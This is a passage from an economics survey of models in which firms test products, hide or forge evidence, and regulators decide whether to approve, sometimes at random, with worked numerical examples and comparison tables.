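The firm in McClellan's model knows more than the agency but is still unsure about its product. *Reputation and Survival* (Bar-Isaac, 2003) considers sellers who know exactly how good their product is. A seller offers one unit per period, and customers learn about quality from public successes and failures. Customers pay what they expect the product to be worth, so a seller with a poor reputation may have to sell at a loss.

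If the seller knows no more than the customers, it stops once its reputation falls below a cut-off, and a good seller can leave after a run of bad luck. If it knows its quality, there is an equilibrium in which a good seller never leaves. A bad seller stays for certain while its reputation is above some floor λ₀, and below that it leaves at random. The working paper, Bar-Isaac (2001), in *Self-Confidence and Survival*, gives the probability that it stays at a lower reputation λ as

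λ(1 − λ₀)/[(1 − λ)λ₀].

If the floor is 0.3 and bad luck brings the seller's reputation down to 0.2, a bad seller stays 58% of the time. Customers who see the seller stay raise their estimate back to 0.3, which makes the price just high enough for a bad seller to be indifferent between staying and leaving. A good seller strictly prefers to stay because it expects future results to improve its reputation. Other equilibria exist, including one with no trade at all, but they require arbitrary beliefs about a seller who unexpectedly stays.

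Daley and Green (2012), in *Waiting for News in the Market for Lemons*, find similar behaviour in a seller with one asset to sell while news about it arrives. When buyers are optimistic, the asset sells immediately. When buyers' beliefs are in between, both sides wait for news instead of trading. When buyers are pessimistic, some owners of bad assets sell at a low price, which raises buyers' opinion of those who hold out.

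*Waiting for News in the Dynamic Market for Lemons* (Daley and Green, 2009), an earlier draft, shows how this works in a two-period example. A start-up is worth 7.5 to buyers if it is a hit and 2.5 if it is a letdown. When buyers think the chance of a hit is below 12.5%, they offer 2.5. The owner of a hit refuses, and the owner of a letdown accepts just often enough that buyers put the chance of a hit at 12.5% after a refusal. If the initial chance is 5%, the owner of a letdown accepts 63% of the time.

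In both models, only the weak seller randomises between leaving and staying. Buyers pay what they think the product is worth, and the price adjusts until the weak seller is indifferent. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the probability of approval, rather than a price, makes the weak firm indifferent. Another difference is that Daley and Green's weak seller leaves by making a sale, whereas a firm that withdraws an application gets nothing.

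*Reputation Concerns in Risky Experimentation* (Chen, Ishida and Suen, 2021) studies agents who differ in ability. More able agents are more likely to succeed early, but they also learn faster when a project is unpromising, which gives them a reason to quit sooner. Less able agents may hold out to look like them. The two groups then tend to quit at similar times, so persistence is a weaker sign of ability than in Bar-Isaac's model.

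### Paying firms to continue

An agency can also keep firms testing by sharing the cost. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes that a regulator refund part of a developer's total trial spending, but only if the product is approved. The developer chooses how many patients to include in each trial, or drops out. Neither side knows how effective the product is.

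The regulator scores each trial with an e-value, a measure of evidence that she can multiply across trials. She approves once the product reaches 1/κ, where κ is the highest probability of a wrong approval she will tolerate. If the existing treatment works for half of patients, a trial with n patients and X successes scores exp(X − 0.6201n). At κ = 0.05 the product must reach 20, so a developer with a single trial of 100 patients needs 66 successes. Two trials of 50 patients with 33 successes each would also be enough. The probability of a wrong approval stays at or below κ however often the developer looks at the results and decides whether to continue.

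The refund makes past spending relevant to the decision to quit. Suppose a licence is worth 100, a developer has already spent 60, and one last trial costing 20 has a 15% chance of success. Without the refund, the trial is worth 0.15 × 100 − 20 = −5, and the developer quits. With a 50% refund, approval would bring in 100 plus half of the 80 spent, so the trial is worth 0.15 × 140 − 20 = 1. A developer who had spent nothing before the trial would refuse it even with the refund, because it would be worth 0.15 × 110 − 20 = −3.5.

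In simulations based on data about antibiotics, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that their protocol could raise social utility by more than 35% compared with standard, non-sequential protocols. Some of that gain may come from testing in stages rather than from the subsidy. Unlike McClellan's solution, the protocol keeps the evidence standard fixed, so it encourages applicants to persist without loosening the limit on wrong approvals, but the regulator has to pay for the subsidy.

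### What makes the decision-maker randomise

All of these models produce withdrawal, but only one also produces random approval.

| Model | What the sender knows at the start | How the other side responds | How senders leave | Random approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and Ottaviani | Same as the DM | Fixed approval threshold | At a cut-off | No |
| McClellan, shared information | Same as the DM | Falling threshold | At a cut-off | No |
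| McClellan, private information | Better estimate of quality | Choice of tracks, with commitment | At cut-offs that depend on the track | No |
| Artola Velasco and colleagues | Uncertain about quality | Fixed evidence standard and a subsidy | When another trial is not worth its cost | No |
| Bar-Isaac, informed seller | Exact type | Price equal to expected value | Bad sellers leave at random | No |
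| Daley and Green | Exact type | Competing offers | Bad sellers sell at random when beliefs are low | No |
| Carpenter and Ting | Better estimate of quality | Approval or rejection, without commitment | Low types often withdraw at random | Yes |

Senders will sometimes withdraw if testing or staying in the market costs them something and their prospects can worsen. For withdrawal to be random in these models, senders must also have private information, so that a weak sender can gain by being mistaken for a strong one.

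Random approval in Carpenter and Ting's model requires further conditions. The regulator must choose between approval and rejection without having committed to a rule, and must want to approve some firms with a given record but not others. Low types must be common enough that she would refuse approval if they all submitted, yet they must still find it worthwhile to try for approval. Commitment to a rule removes random approval in McClellan's model but not in Honryo's.

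All these results also assume that the DM can see the tests take place. Henry and Ottaviani note that a firm could observe its test results privately without changing their equilibrium if it could prove those results and the agency knew how long the research had lasted.

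## Tests the decision-maker cannot see

An agency often cannot tell how much research a firm has done. The pump maker may bring one good report because it ran one test, or because it ran twelve and eleven failed. Testing is hidden when the DM cannot observe whether it took place. In Honryo's game, by contrast, the agency knows how many tests the firm has run, and therefore how many reports it has not seen. In Dye's model, the agency is unsure whether the firm has any evidence, but chance determines whether it does. With hidden testing, the firm itself decides how much evidence there is, and it may keep testing because the earlier results were bad.

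Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. Its owner wants to convince a buyer that it has two heads. He tosses it in private, up to n times, and reports a head as soon as he gets one. A two-headed coin always gives him a head to report, and a fair coin does so with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. After one reported head, the buyer should therefore put the probability that the coin has two heads at 1/(2 − 1/2ⁿ).

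| Private tosses allowed, n | Chance that a fair coin gives a head to report | Buyer's belief that the coin has two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 75% | 57.1% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 50.8% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 50.02% |

If the owner can toss the coin ten times, his report is still true, but the buyer learns almost nothing from it. If she knows that he can toss it exactly ten times, she can ask for ten heads, which a fair coin has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing. But if he can toss it as often as he likes, a patient owner of a fair coin can collect any number of heads. A good result is evidence of a good product only if there is a limit on how long the owner of a bad product will keep trying.

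### Extra research to win trust

Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, found that a firm can be worse off when the agency cannot see how many tests the firm runs. In his model, a biased sender decides in advance how much research to do and then reports as much of it as he likes. Suppose the agency expects the pump maker to run ten tests. If the firm runs six and shows all six results, the agency assumes that it is hiding four failures. The firm might prefer to run six tests and be believed, as it would be if the agency were watching. Since it cannot prove that it ran only six, it runs more, and in equilibrium it discloses everything it finds.

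The firm is worse off than if the agency could observe its research, but Henry shows that the extra research can benefit society. A law requiring firms to disclose all their results can then do harm, because it removes their reason for doing the extra research. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* also identifies cases in which the firm does withhold evidence, which strengthen the argument for such a law.

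Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009) give a similar warning about drug trials in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*. They find that a compulsory register of trials and a voluntary database of results are together enough to make all trials and results public, presumably because withholding the results of a registered trial looks suspicious. But this transparency also makes firms less willing to run trials.

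In Henry's full-disclosure equilibrium, the agency learns everything the firm knows, so it does not need to approve at random to deter weak firms it cannot identify. Firms also do not drop out partway, because they fix the amount of research before they start.

### How costly tests keep a report persuasive

In *Strategic Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) let the firm decide after each result whether to test again. The agency can no longer work out how many tests the firm ran, so the unraveling argument fails. Each test costs the firm c, and approval is worth V to it. The product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a test gives the right answer with probability p. The agency approves a firm that shows enough good reports, provided that seeing them makes the agency sufficiently confident in the product.

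Suppose p is 7/8, V is 4c, and one good report is enough. The first test succeeds half the time, so it is worth 2c to the firm, twice what it costs. If it fails, the firm thinks its pump has only a one-in-eight chance of being good. A second test would then succeed with probability 0.22, which makes it worth less than c, so the firm gives up. The agency can work this out too, so it knows that any good report came from the first test and can be 87.5% confident in the pump. In general, the agency can take one good report at face value if V/c is at least 2 and below 1/(2p(1 − p)), which is 4.57 here.

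If the licence is worth six times the cost of a test, a firm whose first test fails will try once more. The same report then justifies only 81% confidence. If the licence is worth eight times the cost, the firm keeps testing even if it is sure the pump is bad, because a bad pump still has a one-in-eight chance of passing each test. Every firm eventually gets a good report, so the report is worthless. Felgenhauer and Schulte conclude that identical evidence can deserve less trust when it comes from someone with more at stake. A small environmental group, for example, may be more persuasive than a big firm with the same evidence.

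The agency can respond by asking for more reports. The table returns to the case in which V is four times c.

| Good reports required | Bad pumps approved per 1,000 | Good pumps abandoned per 1,000 | Firm's average payoff, as a share of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 15 | 69 | 0.04 |

A firm that needs two good reports gives up immediately if its first test fails. If the first succeeds and the second fails, it runs a third test and gives up if that fails too. The agency prefers the higher standard here, and the firm prefers the lower one.

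Asking for more reports does not always work. If tests are free, no number of reports will persuade the agency. If the agency can read only five reports, they cannot persuade it when a test costs a fortieth of the licence's value or less. Felgenhauer and Schulte think this may be one reason science has strict rules about acceptable methods, since such rules make good results harder to obtain and therefore more convincing.

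The agency never approves at random in these equilibria. Firms stop after enough failures, and those with bad products stop more often. But the model assumes that reading reports costs the agency nothing. If reading had a cost, a requirement of two reports could fail as it does in Honryo's game.

### When both sides prefer hidden tests

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) studies tests that cost nothing but must end by a deadline. Its main application is a product already on the market, such as a drug in post-approval studies. At the deadline, the DM decides whether to keep or remove the product. The model also applies to first approvals.

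The firm and the agency both want to keep a good pump and remove a bad one, but they differ in how sure they need to be. The firm wants to keep the pump if the probability that it is good is at least s_A, while the agency requires a higher probability, s_DM. Neither side knows the quality at the start. As the firm tests, conclusive proof of the pump's quality arrives at rate λ₁ if the pump is good and at a lower rate λ₀ if it is bad. Because proof usually comes sooner for good pumps, a pump looks worse the longer the tests continue without proof.

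Suppose 60% of pumps are good, the deadline T is one year away, λ₁ is 2, λ₀ is 1 and the agency's standard is 0.5. After about five months (t*) of tests with no proof either way, a pump has only an even chance of being good. If the agency can see the tests, a firm that stops at t* keeps its pump on the market, but if it continues and still finds nothing, the agency will remove the pump.

Herresthal proves that observed testing has a unique equilibrium, assuming that an indifferent firm stops. The firm always stops once it has proof. Without proof, it stops at t* if

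s_A/(1 − s_A) ≤ [s_DM/(1 − s_DM)] e^(−λ₁(T − t*)),

which here means that its standard is no higher than about 0.23. Otherwise it tests until the deadline. It also does so if the agency would remove the pump without further evidence, because it then has nothing to lose.

If the tests are hidden, the firm can test all year and come forward only with proof that the pump is bad. The agency keeps every pump it hears nothing about, since 80% of them are good. The table compares two firms, with standards of 0.2 and 0.3.

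| Firm's standard | Tests | When the firm stops if it has no proof | Good pumps removed per 1,000 | Bad pumps kept per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Observed | After 5 months | 0 | 267 |
| 0.2 | Hidden | At the deadline | 0 | 147 |
| 0.3 | Observed | At the deadline | 81 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Hidden | At the deadline | 0 | 147 |

When the agency can see the tests, the firm with the lower standard stops early, because further results might worry the agency without worrying the firm. Hiding the tests removes this risk, so the firm tests for another seven months and finds another 120 bad pumps, which both sides want off the market. The other firm would have tested all year anyway, so secrecy only helps it to keep pumps that the agency would have removed, and the agency makes 147 mistakes instead of 81. A compulsory trial register would therefore help the agency with the second firm but make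 both sides worse off with the first.

Hidden testing has another equilibrium, in which the agency removes every pump it hears nothing about. The outcome is then the same as when the agency can see the tests. If the agency's standard is above 0.80, this is the only possible outcome.

The agency cannot randomise when a firm stays silent if firms test until the deadline. If it kept only some of the silent firms' pumps, every firm with proof that its pump is good would disclose it to avoid the risk of removal. The silent firms would then be those with no proof that their pumps are good or bad. Only 36% of their pumps are good, so the agency would remove them all.

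Inspecting at random can lead to fewer mistakes than seeing none of the tests or all of them. Suppose the agency has a 0.67 probability of seeing the records of the firm with the lower standard, which is just low enough to keep the firm testing until the deadline. On average, the agency then makes 103 mistakes per 1,000 pumps, removing 55 good ones and keeping 48 bad ones. It makes 147 if the tests are hidden and 267 if it observes them all.

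The benefit of secrecy depends on the firm itself wanting to withdraw a dangerous pump, perhaps because it fears lawsuits. If it wanted approval regardless of quality, like the firms in Honryo's game, hidden and observed testing would give the same payoffs. Impatience can also remove the benefit. A firm that dislikes delay reports proof as soon as it finds it, so the agency can infer from continued silence that the firm has none. Herresthal notes that an equilibrium without this problem still exists if evidence builds up gradually.

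### When a report must include all earlier results

An agency may be able to ban cherry-picking even if it cannot tell when a firm's research ended. In Lou (2023), *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, a sender who shows one result must also show every earlier one but can hide later ones.

This rule turns a series of decisions into a single choice. Each new test divides an earlier result into more detailed ones. For example, "passed the alarm test" becomes either "passed both the alarm and battery tests" or "passed the alarm test but failed the battery test". A plan of tests is therefore equivalent to one detailed test, and hiding the later results is equivalent to describing its outcome less precisely. Lou shows that we can assume the sender reveals everything, because if he would give the same report after two different outcomes, he could instead choose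 a test that does not distinguish them. We still have to check whether he would gain from running one more secret test and reporting it only if it went well.

In Lou's example, an assistant professor's research is good with probability 1/5. The dean gives him a small pay rise if she thinks this probability is at least 2/5, and a big one if she thinks it is at least 4/5. The small rise is worth 1 to him and the big one 1.2. If the dean could observe all his tests, he would choose one that good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight. He would pass half the time and get the small rise whenever he passed, for an average payoff of 0.5.

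In private, however, a professor who had passed would run a second test that settled the question, and show the result only if it was good. The dean would then know that anyone showing only the first pass had bad research. The professor's best option is a stricter first test, which bad research passes only one time in sixteen. A pass now earns him the big rise, so he has nothing to gain from testing again. He passes a quarter of the time, and his average payoff falls to 0.3. (The draft gives the chance of a big rise as 40%, but the test it describes implies 25%.)

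The dean does not randomise, and the professor stops after one test whether he passes or fails. If the dean could only say yes or no, the professor would not be tempted to test again in secret, because once he had a yes, he could not improve on it.

### Can the sender do as well as with a promise?

The professor would do better if he could promise not to run more tests. A sender's commitment payoff is the most he could get by committing to a test and to disclosing its result. (In the earlier discussion, the decision-maker was the one who committed.) Two groups of economists have independently asked whether a sender can get this payoff without committing, and their answers seem to conflict.

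In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), the sender can run one public test and then some private ones, whose results he can show or hide. Only he knows how many private tests he can run. In the paper's example, the DM chooses 0, 2 or 3, and the sender's payoff is the number she chooses. She chooses 0 if the probability of the good state is below 1/3, 3 if it is above 2/3, and 2 in between. We can think of her choice as the number of regions in which a firm may sell its pump.

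Suppose a quarter of pumps are good. If the firm could commit, it would choose a test that every good pump and two-thirds of bad pumps pass. A pass raises the probability that the pump is good to 1/3, just enough for a licence in two regions. The firm passes three-quarters of the time, so its average payoff is 1.5. If the firm cannot commit, then after passing it can secretly run a second test that reveals whether the pump is good, and show the result only if it is. If the agency still trusted the first pass, the firm would gain a third region with a good pump and lose nothing with a bad one. Dai and colleagues call the agency's belief non-credible if the sender could gain in this way. In this example, all beliefs strictly between 0 and 2/3 are non-credible.

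This temptation does no harm if the agency knows how many private tests the firm can run. A firm that can run exactly five can run five meaningless tests and show them all, which proves that it has hidden nothing. The temptation becomes a problem when the agency is unsure and many different numbers are reasonably likely. A firm that can run one more test than another can always copy the other's strategy and use the spare test to look for proof. If the average payoff were close to the commitment payoff, each extra test would have to add at least a fixed amount. With enough possible numbers of tests, some firms would have to get more than three regions, which is impossible. So the sender falls short of the commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if the agency can randomise. But if the agency is almost certain of the number, some equilibrium brings the sender close to that payoff.

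Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, make all tests private and still find an equilibrium in which the sender gets his full commitment payoff. They assume he can always run at least one test, and that the decision-maker has a response harsh enough to deter unexpected disclosures. Such a response always exists if the sender's preferences do not depend on quality.

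In their example, a buyer gains 1 from adopting a good product and loses 3 from adopting a bad one, so she needs to be 75% sure that it is good. Half of all products are good. If the seller could commit, he would choose a test that every good product and a third of bad ones pass. Suppose instead that he runs tests privately, with one guaranteed and an even chance of being able to run another after each. He can then use a stricter test, which only a fifth of bad products pass, repeat it as often as he can, and show a pass if he gets one. A third of bad products eventually get a pass, just as they would with commitment. A pass from a single test would make the buyer 83% sure, but she is only 75% sure because she knows he may have repeated it.

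The buyer adopts every product that has passed a test, so acceptance is never random. Sellers of bad products do not stop early, because tests are free and their product might pass the next one.

The two results differ mainly in how the DM may react to surprises. In the example with three regions, Arieli and Stewart's main solution concept lets the agency treat a pump as bad even after unexpected proof that it is good, which removes the firm's reason to look for proof. Dai and colleagues rule out such beliefs. When Arieli and Stewart also require beliefs to respect the evidence, and the sender's preferences do not depend on quality, their condition becomes the same as Dai and colleagues', which is that the sender's best test must not lead to a non-credible belief. Requiring beliefs to respect the evidence seems more realistic for licensing, since an agency could hardly refuse a pump because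 the firm had proved it safe.

For a yes-or-no decision, the sender can get his commitment payoff under both approaches, because an approved firm has nothing to gain from more proof. The conflict matters only when the agency has intermediate options, such as a provisional licence. But Arieli and Stewart's result also depends on the sender always being able to run a test. If some sellers in the adoption example could not run one, the commitment payoff would be unattainable. The buyer would have to reject sellers who showed nothing, including some with good products, whereas under the seller's best test the buyer never rejects a good product.

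The commitment payoff is the best outcome for the sender, but it may be a poor one for the DM. In the adoption example, the buyer's losses on bad products cancel her gains on good ones, so she does no better than by rejecting everything.

### A regulator judged in hindsight

All these models assume that the DM knows how likely each kind of product is. In Malladi (2020), *Judged in Hindsight*, the regulator has no such probabilities. She expects critics to learn the product's quality later and compare her decision with the best one. Her regret is how much worse her decision was, and she commits to the rule that minimizes her largest possible regret.

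Suppose first that the firm has no evidence, and that approving its pump could be worth anything from −2 to 1 to the public. Full approval risks a regret of 2, and refusal risks a regret of 1. If the regulator approves the pump for a share y of the market, she risks a regret of 2y if it is bad and 1 − y if it is good. These are equal when y is 1/3, and her regret then cannot exceed 2/3. Malladi interprets y as a share of the market or as a delay before approval. It is not the probability of approval in a lottery, because a lottery would end in full approval or refusal, and either could be a larger mistake.

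The firm can also run trials and hide the failures, but it cannot invent successes. If a trial costs k and succeeds with probability q, each success costs k/q on average. A firm with a good pump might run trials that cost 1 and succeed 80% of the time, so each success costs it 1.25. A firm with a bad pump whose trials succeed only 20% of the time would pay the same per success if its trials cost 0.25. If a licence is worth the same to both firms, they have the same incentives under any rule, so the decision-maker cannot tell them apart by the number of successes they show.

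Under a simple cut-off, some firms with good products do not apply because their trials are too expensive, while some with bad products and cheap trials keep running trials until they qualify. The regulator can reduce her largest regret with a sliding scale that gives firms a larger share of the market when they show more successes.

If critics also blame the regulator for the cost of trials, she may give limited approval to firms that show no evidence. Malladi compares this to a regulatory sandbox, where firms can try a new product on a small scale. When every firm gets at least limited approval, a full licence offers less additional benefit, so better firms need fewer successes to distinguish themselves.

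Partial approval depends on the regulator's uncertainty and on her fear of both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Malladi shows that a cut-off is enough if she can assign probabilities to the different types of firm, or if nobody blames her for wrong rejections. The rule is not random in any of these cases. Weak firms avoid testing only if successes cost them too much compared with what approval is worth, and a weak firm with cheap trials may test for longer than a strong one with expensive trials.

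## Evidence that may be false

In all the models so far, the firm could hide a test report but not forge one. Real agencies cannot rule out forgery. Some carmakers have programmed engines to run cleanly only during an emissions test, and the medical device company Theranos attracted investors with a fake product. Forgery gives weak firms another way to get approval. The agency may still approve at random, but in some models it randomises when to give up or whom to inspect instead. In others, the test itself is random.

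### What a claim can prove

Evidence can be useful without being proof. In *Covert learning and disclosure*, Escudé (2026) models the whole range, from worthless evidence to proof, with a "verifiability structure". A sender who has learned that his product is good with probability s can send any message in a set M(s). A message proves something only if some senders cannot send it.

| Verifiability structure | What the sender can say |
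|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure | He must report s exactly |
| Full verifiability | He can prove s exactly, but he may also be able to hide it |
| Dye's structure | He can prove s or claim to know nothing, and if he knows nothing he cannot prove it |
| Certifiable thresholds | He can prove that s is at least some level, such as 0.5 |
| Grades | He must show a grade that covers a range of values of s |
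| Cheap talk | He can say anything, whatever he has learned |

In Escudé's model, the sender first decides in secret what to learn, and learning is free. Suppose a quarter of pumps are good. The agency licenses a pump for one region if it is at least 40% sure that the pump is good, and for three regions if it is at least 80% sure. A firm can get a certificate only if it has learned that its pump is at least 50% likely to be good. Otherwise it can only stay silent.

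If the agency could watch the research, the firm would choose a test that showed either that the pump was certainly bad or that it was 80% likely to be good. It would get the good result 31% of the time, for an average of 0.94 regions. But if the research is secret, the firm can switch to an easier test, whose good result means the pump is only 70% likely to be good, and show the same certificate more often. The agency expects this, so it stops believing that a certified pump is 80% likely to be good. In the only stable outcome, the firm uses the easiest test that still earns the certificate. It passes half the time and gets one region when it does, so its average falls to 0.5.

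Escudé proves that the same logic holds widely when quality is either good or bad and the sender always prefers the DM to be more optimistic. The DM correctly assumes that each message comes from the worst sender who could have sent it. The result requires the sender to have at least one message that would improve his payoff even under this assumption. Cheap talk never meets this condition, so a sender who can't prove anything doesn't benefit from secret research.

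Stronger proof usually helps the sender. If the firm could also get a certificate that made the agency 90% sure a pump was good, it would aim for that one and raise its average to 0.83 regions. But stronger proof can also hurt the sender. Suppose half of all pumps are good, and the agency grants two regions instead of one when it is moderately confident. Without any certificate, a silent firm gets two regions. Once the 90% certificate exists, the agency expects every firm to try for it and treats silence as a sign of failure, so the firm's average falls from two regions to 1.67.

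The DM does best when the sender can prove that his product is certainly good but can prove no weaker claim. He then has a reason to learn everything, and she learns everything too. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) gives another case in which less reliable evidence can help the receiver. The sender in that paper commissions a study and can influence the report with some probability. The receiver may gain when this probability rises, probably because the sender has to commission a more informative study to be believed.

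The agency has no reason to approve at random in the pump example, because the firm's research takes it exactly to a level the certificate can prove. No firm withdraws partway through, since learning is free and happens all at once.

### Fakes and deadlines

An agency that cannot tell a real project from a fake may still learn something from how long the project took. Boleslavsky and Taylor (2024), in *Make it 'til you fake it*, study a developer who submits a project for approval. An ethical developer submits only real projects, while a strategic one will also submit a fake if it benefits from doing so. A real project takes an uncertain amount of time, whereas a fake can be produced immediately, at a cost.

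If the agency approved every early submission, impatient strategic developers would fake immediately, and the agency would want to reject what they sent. But if it rejected them all, nobody would bother to fake, and it would be turning away real projects. The unique equilibrium therefore begins with a "phase of doubt" in which strategic developers fake at random times and the agency approves at random. After that, the agency can trust every submission.

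A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the doubt ends. Suppose that 40% of pump makers are strategic. Every firm completes real pumps at a rate of one per year and submits only once. The agency gains 1 from approving a real pump and loses 2 from approving a fake. A licence is worth 1 to a firm, and a fake costs it 0.1. Firms discount the future at a continuous rate of 0.5 per year.

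The agency is willing to randomise only if exactly a third of submissions are fakes. Since real pumps arrive at a rate of 1 per year, fakes must arrive at a rate of 0.5. Each fake removes a strategic firm from the pool, so the share of strategic firms among those still working keeps falling. The remaining ones must fake faster and faster to keep up the rate, and they run out after

T = −ln(1 − 0.4)/0.5 = 1.02 years.

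A pump submitted after 13 months looks exactly like one submitted after two months, but the agency trusts the later one because every firm that was going to fake its evidence has done so by then.

The approval probability, a, also has to keep strategic firms indifferent about when to fake. A firm that waits a little longer values the later approval less, but it may complete a real pump and save the cost of a fake. These effects balance if a rises at a rate of 0.5a − 0.15 per year. The probability starts at 72%, reaches 84% after six months and is 100% at the end of the phase. The agency breaks even on submissions during the phase, so its whole gain comes from the pumps of firms still working when the phase ends. These are 216 of every 1,000 firms, all of them ethical.

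Boleslavsky and Taylor find that commitment would help the agency, but the agency would still reject some submissions at random. It would choose one date on which it approves everything, and strategic developers would wait until then to submit their fakes. The agency would therefore know that all earlier submissions were real, but it would still have to reject some of them, because otherwise strategic developers would fake early. In the simplified version, the best date is after two years if the agency does not mind waiting. It would approve only 56% of pumps submitted at the start, but its average gain per firm would rise from 0.22 to 0.56.

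The agency can also gain by handing the decision to someone more cautious. A reviewer who loses 3 from approving a fake, where the agency would lose 2, randomises only if fakes make up a quarter of submissions rather than a third. At that share, the agency gains 0.25 on average from each approval during the phase of doubt. A third remedy is a costly test before approval. The probability that the agency uses the test can rise and then fall.

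In *Waiting For Fake News* (Boleslavsky, 2023), the trouble comes at the end of the process instead. An agency is waiting for news about whether a product is good, and some firms can forge good news that looks real. The firm doesn't know the product's quality either. It gets the same payoff as the agency from an approval but less from a refusal, so it would prefer approval if no news came. It forges because it fears that the agency will soon stop waiting, whereas Boleslavsky and Taylor's developer fakes because he is impatient.

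Suppose half of all pumps are good, and approval is worth 1 to both sides if the pump is good and 0 if it is bad. Refusal is worth 0.6 to the agency and 0.4 to the firm. Both discount the future at 10% per year. News arrives at a rate of 1/(1 + t) after t years, so it becomes less likely over time. If no firm could forge news, the agency would wait 2.3 years and then refuse.

A firm that can forge news would like to wait until just before this deadline, since real news would help it too. But the agency would then distrust last-minute good news and see little point in waiting for it. It would refuse earlier, so the firm would have to forge earlier. Boleslavsky calls the result a "stochastic unraveling" of the agency's original plan. The equilibrium has two deadlines. If one firm in ten can forge news, no firm forges and the agency refuses no one before the soft deadline at 1.4 years. Between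 then and the hard deadline at 2.3 years, firms forge at random times and the agency may refuse at any moment. The agency refuses any firm that remains at the hard deadline.

The agency always approves when good news arrives, even during the second phase, because enough of the news is still real. It randomises only the time at which it refuses a firm that has produced no news. If more than about 64% of firms could forge news, the undisturbed phase would disappear and the agency would gain nothing by waiting.

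The remedies also differ. In this model, the agency can benefit from handing the decision to someone whose view is closer to the firm's and who is therefore more patient with it, because the firm then has less need to forge. If forgers are rare enough, the agency can also gain by promising to wait the full 2.3 years and to believe any good news it receives. It would then approve some pumps on forged news at the deadline, but all earlier news would be real.

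Manipulation does not always lead to random decisions. In *Dynamic Signaling in Wald Options* (Cetemen and Margaria, 2024), the sender knows the truth and can push a noisy public signal up or down at a cost. The DM allows for the push she expects and acts as soon as her belief reaches one of two fixed cut-offs. In one application, an employee who wants a promotion works harder than he otherwise would. This makes his performance more informative, so the employer raises the standard. A sufficiently patient employee would do better if he could commit to not making the extra effort. The sender in this model can only shift a continuous signal, whereas a forger produces one item that settles the decision.

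### Approving dirty cars to discourage cheating

An agency that designs its own test can take cheating into account. In *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022), a regulator commits to an emissions test, and a carmaker can secretly make a car look cleaner than it is. Bigger lies cost the carmaker more. Under fairly mild conditions on this cost, the paper derives the regulator's best test, which sometimes approves dirty cars by design.

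Suppose a car's score is the amount by which it beats the legal limit, and scores are evenly spread between −3 and 2. Approving a car is worth its score to the regulator and 1 to the carmaker. Of every 1,000 cars, 400 are clean enough to deserve approval. Making a car with score s look like one with score t costs the carmaker γ(t − s)/(1 + t − s), where γ measures how hard it is to cheat. The table gives the best test at three values of γ that Perez-Richet and Skreta use.

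| Difficulty of cheating, γ | Pass mark | Clean cars approved | Chance of approval for a car just over the limit | Dirty cars approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 22 |

When cheating is hard, the regulator sets the pass mark at 1 instead of 0. Cars that would score between 0 and 1 without cheating deserve approval but would fail, so their makers cheat just enough to pass. Cheating by that much would cost the maker of a dirty car more than an approval is worth. The regulator therefore makes no mistakes, but only because some carmakers cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and show that every optimal test depends on it.

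When γ is 1.3, even the highest possible pass mark is too low to deter every maker of a dirty car from cheating. The maker of a car just over the limit could spend 0.87 on cheating and be sure of approval, a net gain of 0.13. The regulator removes this incentive by approving such a car 13% of the time if its maker doesn't cheat. Dirtier cars would cost more to disguise, so the regulator can approve them less often, and it need not approve any that score below −1.33.

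When γ is 1, approving every clean car would lead applicants with very dirty cars to cheat. The regulator could discourage this by giving those cars a chance of approval without cheating, but licensing them does too much harm. Instead it refuses a fifth of clean cars at random, which makes cheating less rewarding. If cheating had no downside for applicants, test results would give the regulator no information.

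These lotteries serve a different purpose from those in Honryo's game. His agency approves early to save work, with a probability just high enough to keep weak firms willing to apply. The emissions regulator sometimes approves dirty cars to keep their makers from cheating. Its lottery is also part of the test. The regulator has to commit to the test, but it is willing to follow the result once it is in, and Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that also committing to an approval rule would add nothing.

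When γ is below 1.25 in this example, carmakers too would gain if cheating became harder, because the regulator could then approve cars more often. The regulator can also do better if it can detect how much a carmaker has cheated. It can then give less credit for the same result when the carmaker has cheated more, which deters cheating even when it is easy.

### Catching false claims

If a false claim might fail a check, an applicant who makes one faces a lottery even when the agency's rule is not random. In Ball and Kattwinkel's (2019) *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design*, a principal hears a claim and then chooses a pass-fail test. An applicant's chance of passing each test depends on their type, and anyone can fail on purpose.

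One application is a seller who offers group discounts. Suppose students value a software package at 60 and professionals value it at 90. To sell to both, the seller charges students 60. A professional who claims to be a student passes the check with probability α and otherwise cannot buy. Lying is therefore worth 30α to him, so the seller can charge professionals up to 90 − 30α. If the check catches 60% of false claims, that maximum is 78. At that price, a professional gains no more on average by lying than by telling the truth, so professionals tell the truth. As checks improve, the seller can charge each group close to what it is willing to pay.

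The chance of catching a lie can depend on what the decision-maker is trying to do, as well as on who is lying. In an example from Ball and Kattwinkel, type A can pass the test for type B, type B can pass the test for C, and type C can pass the test for A. An agency that wants to approve only A and B must use B's test, which C fails. One that wants to approve only B and C must use C's test, which A fails. A can therefore imitate B in the first case but not in the second. It is safe to assume a single detection rate only if each type has one test that is best at screening out all the others.

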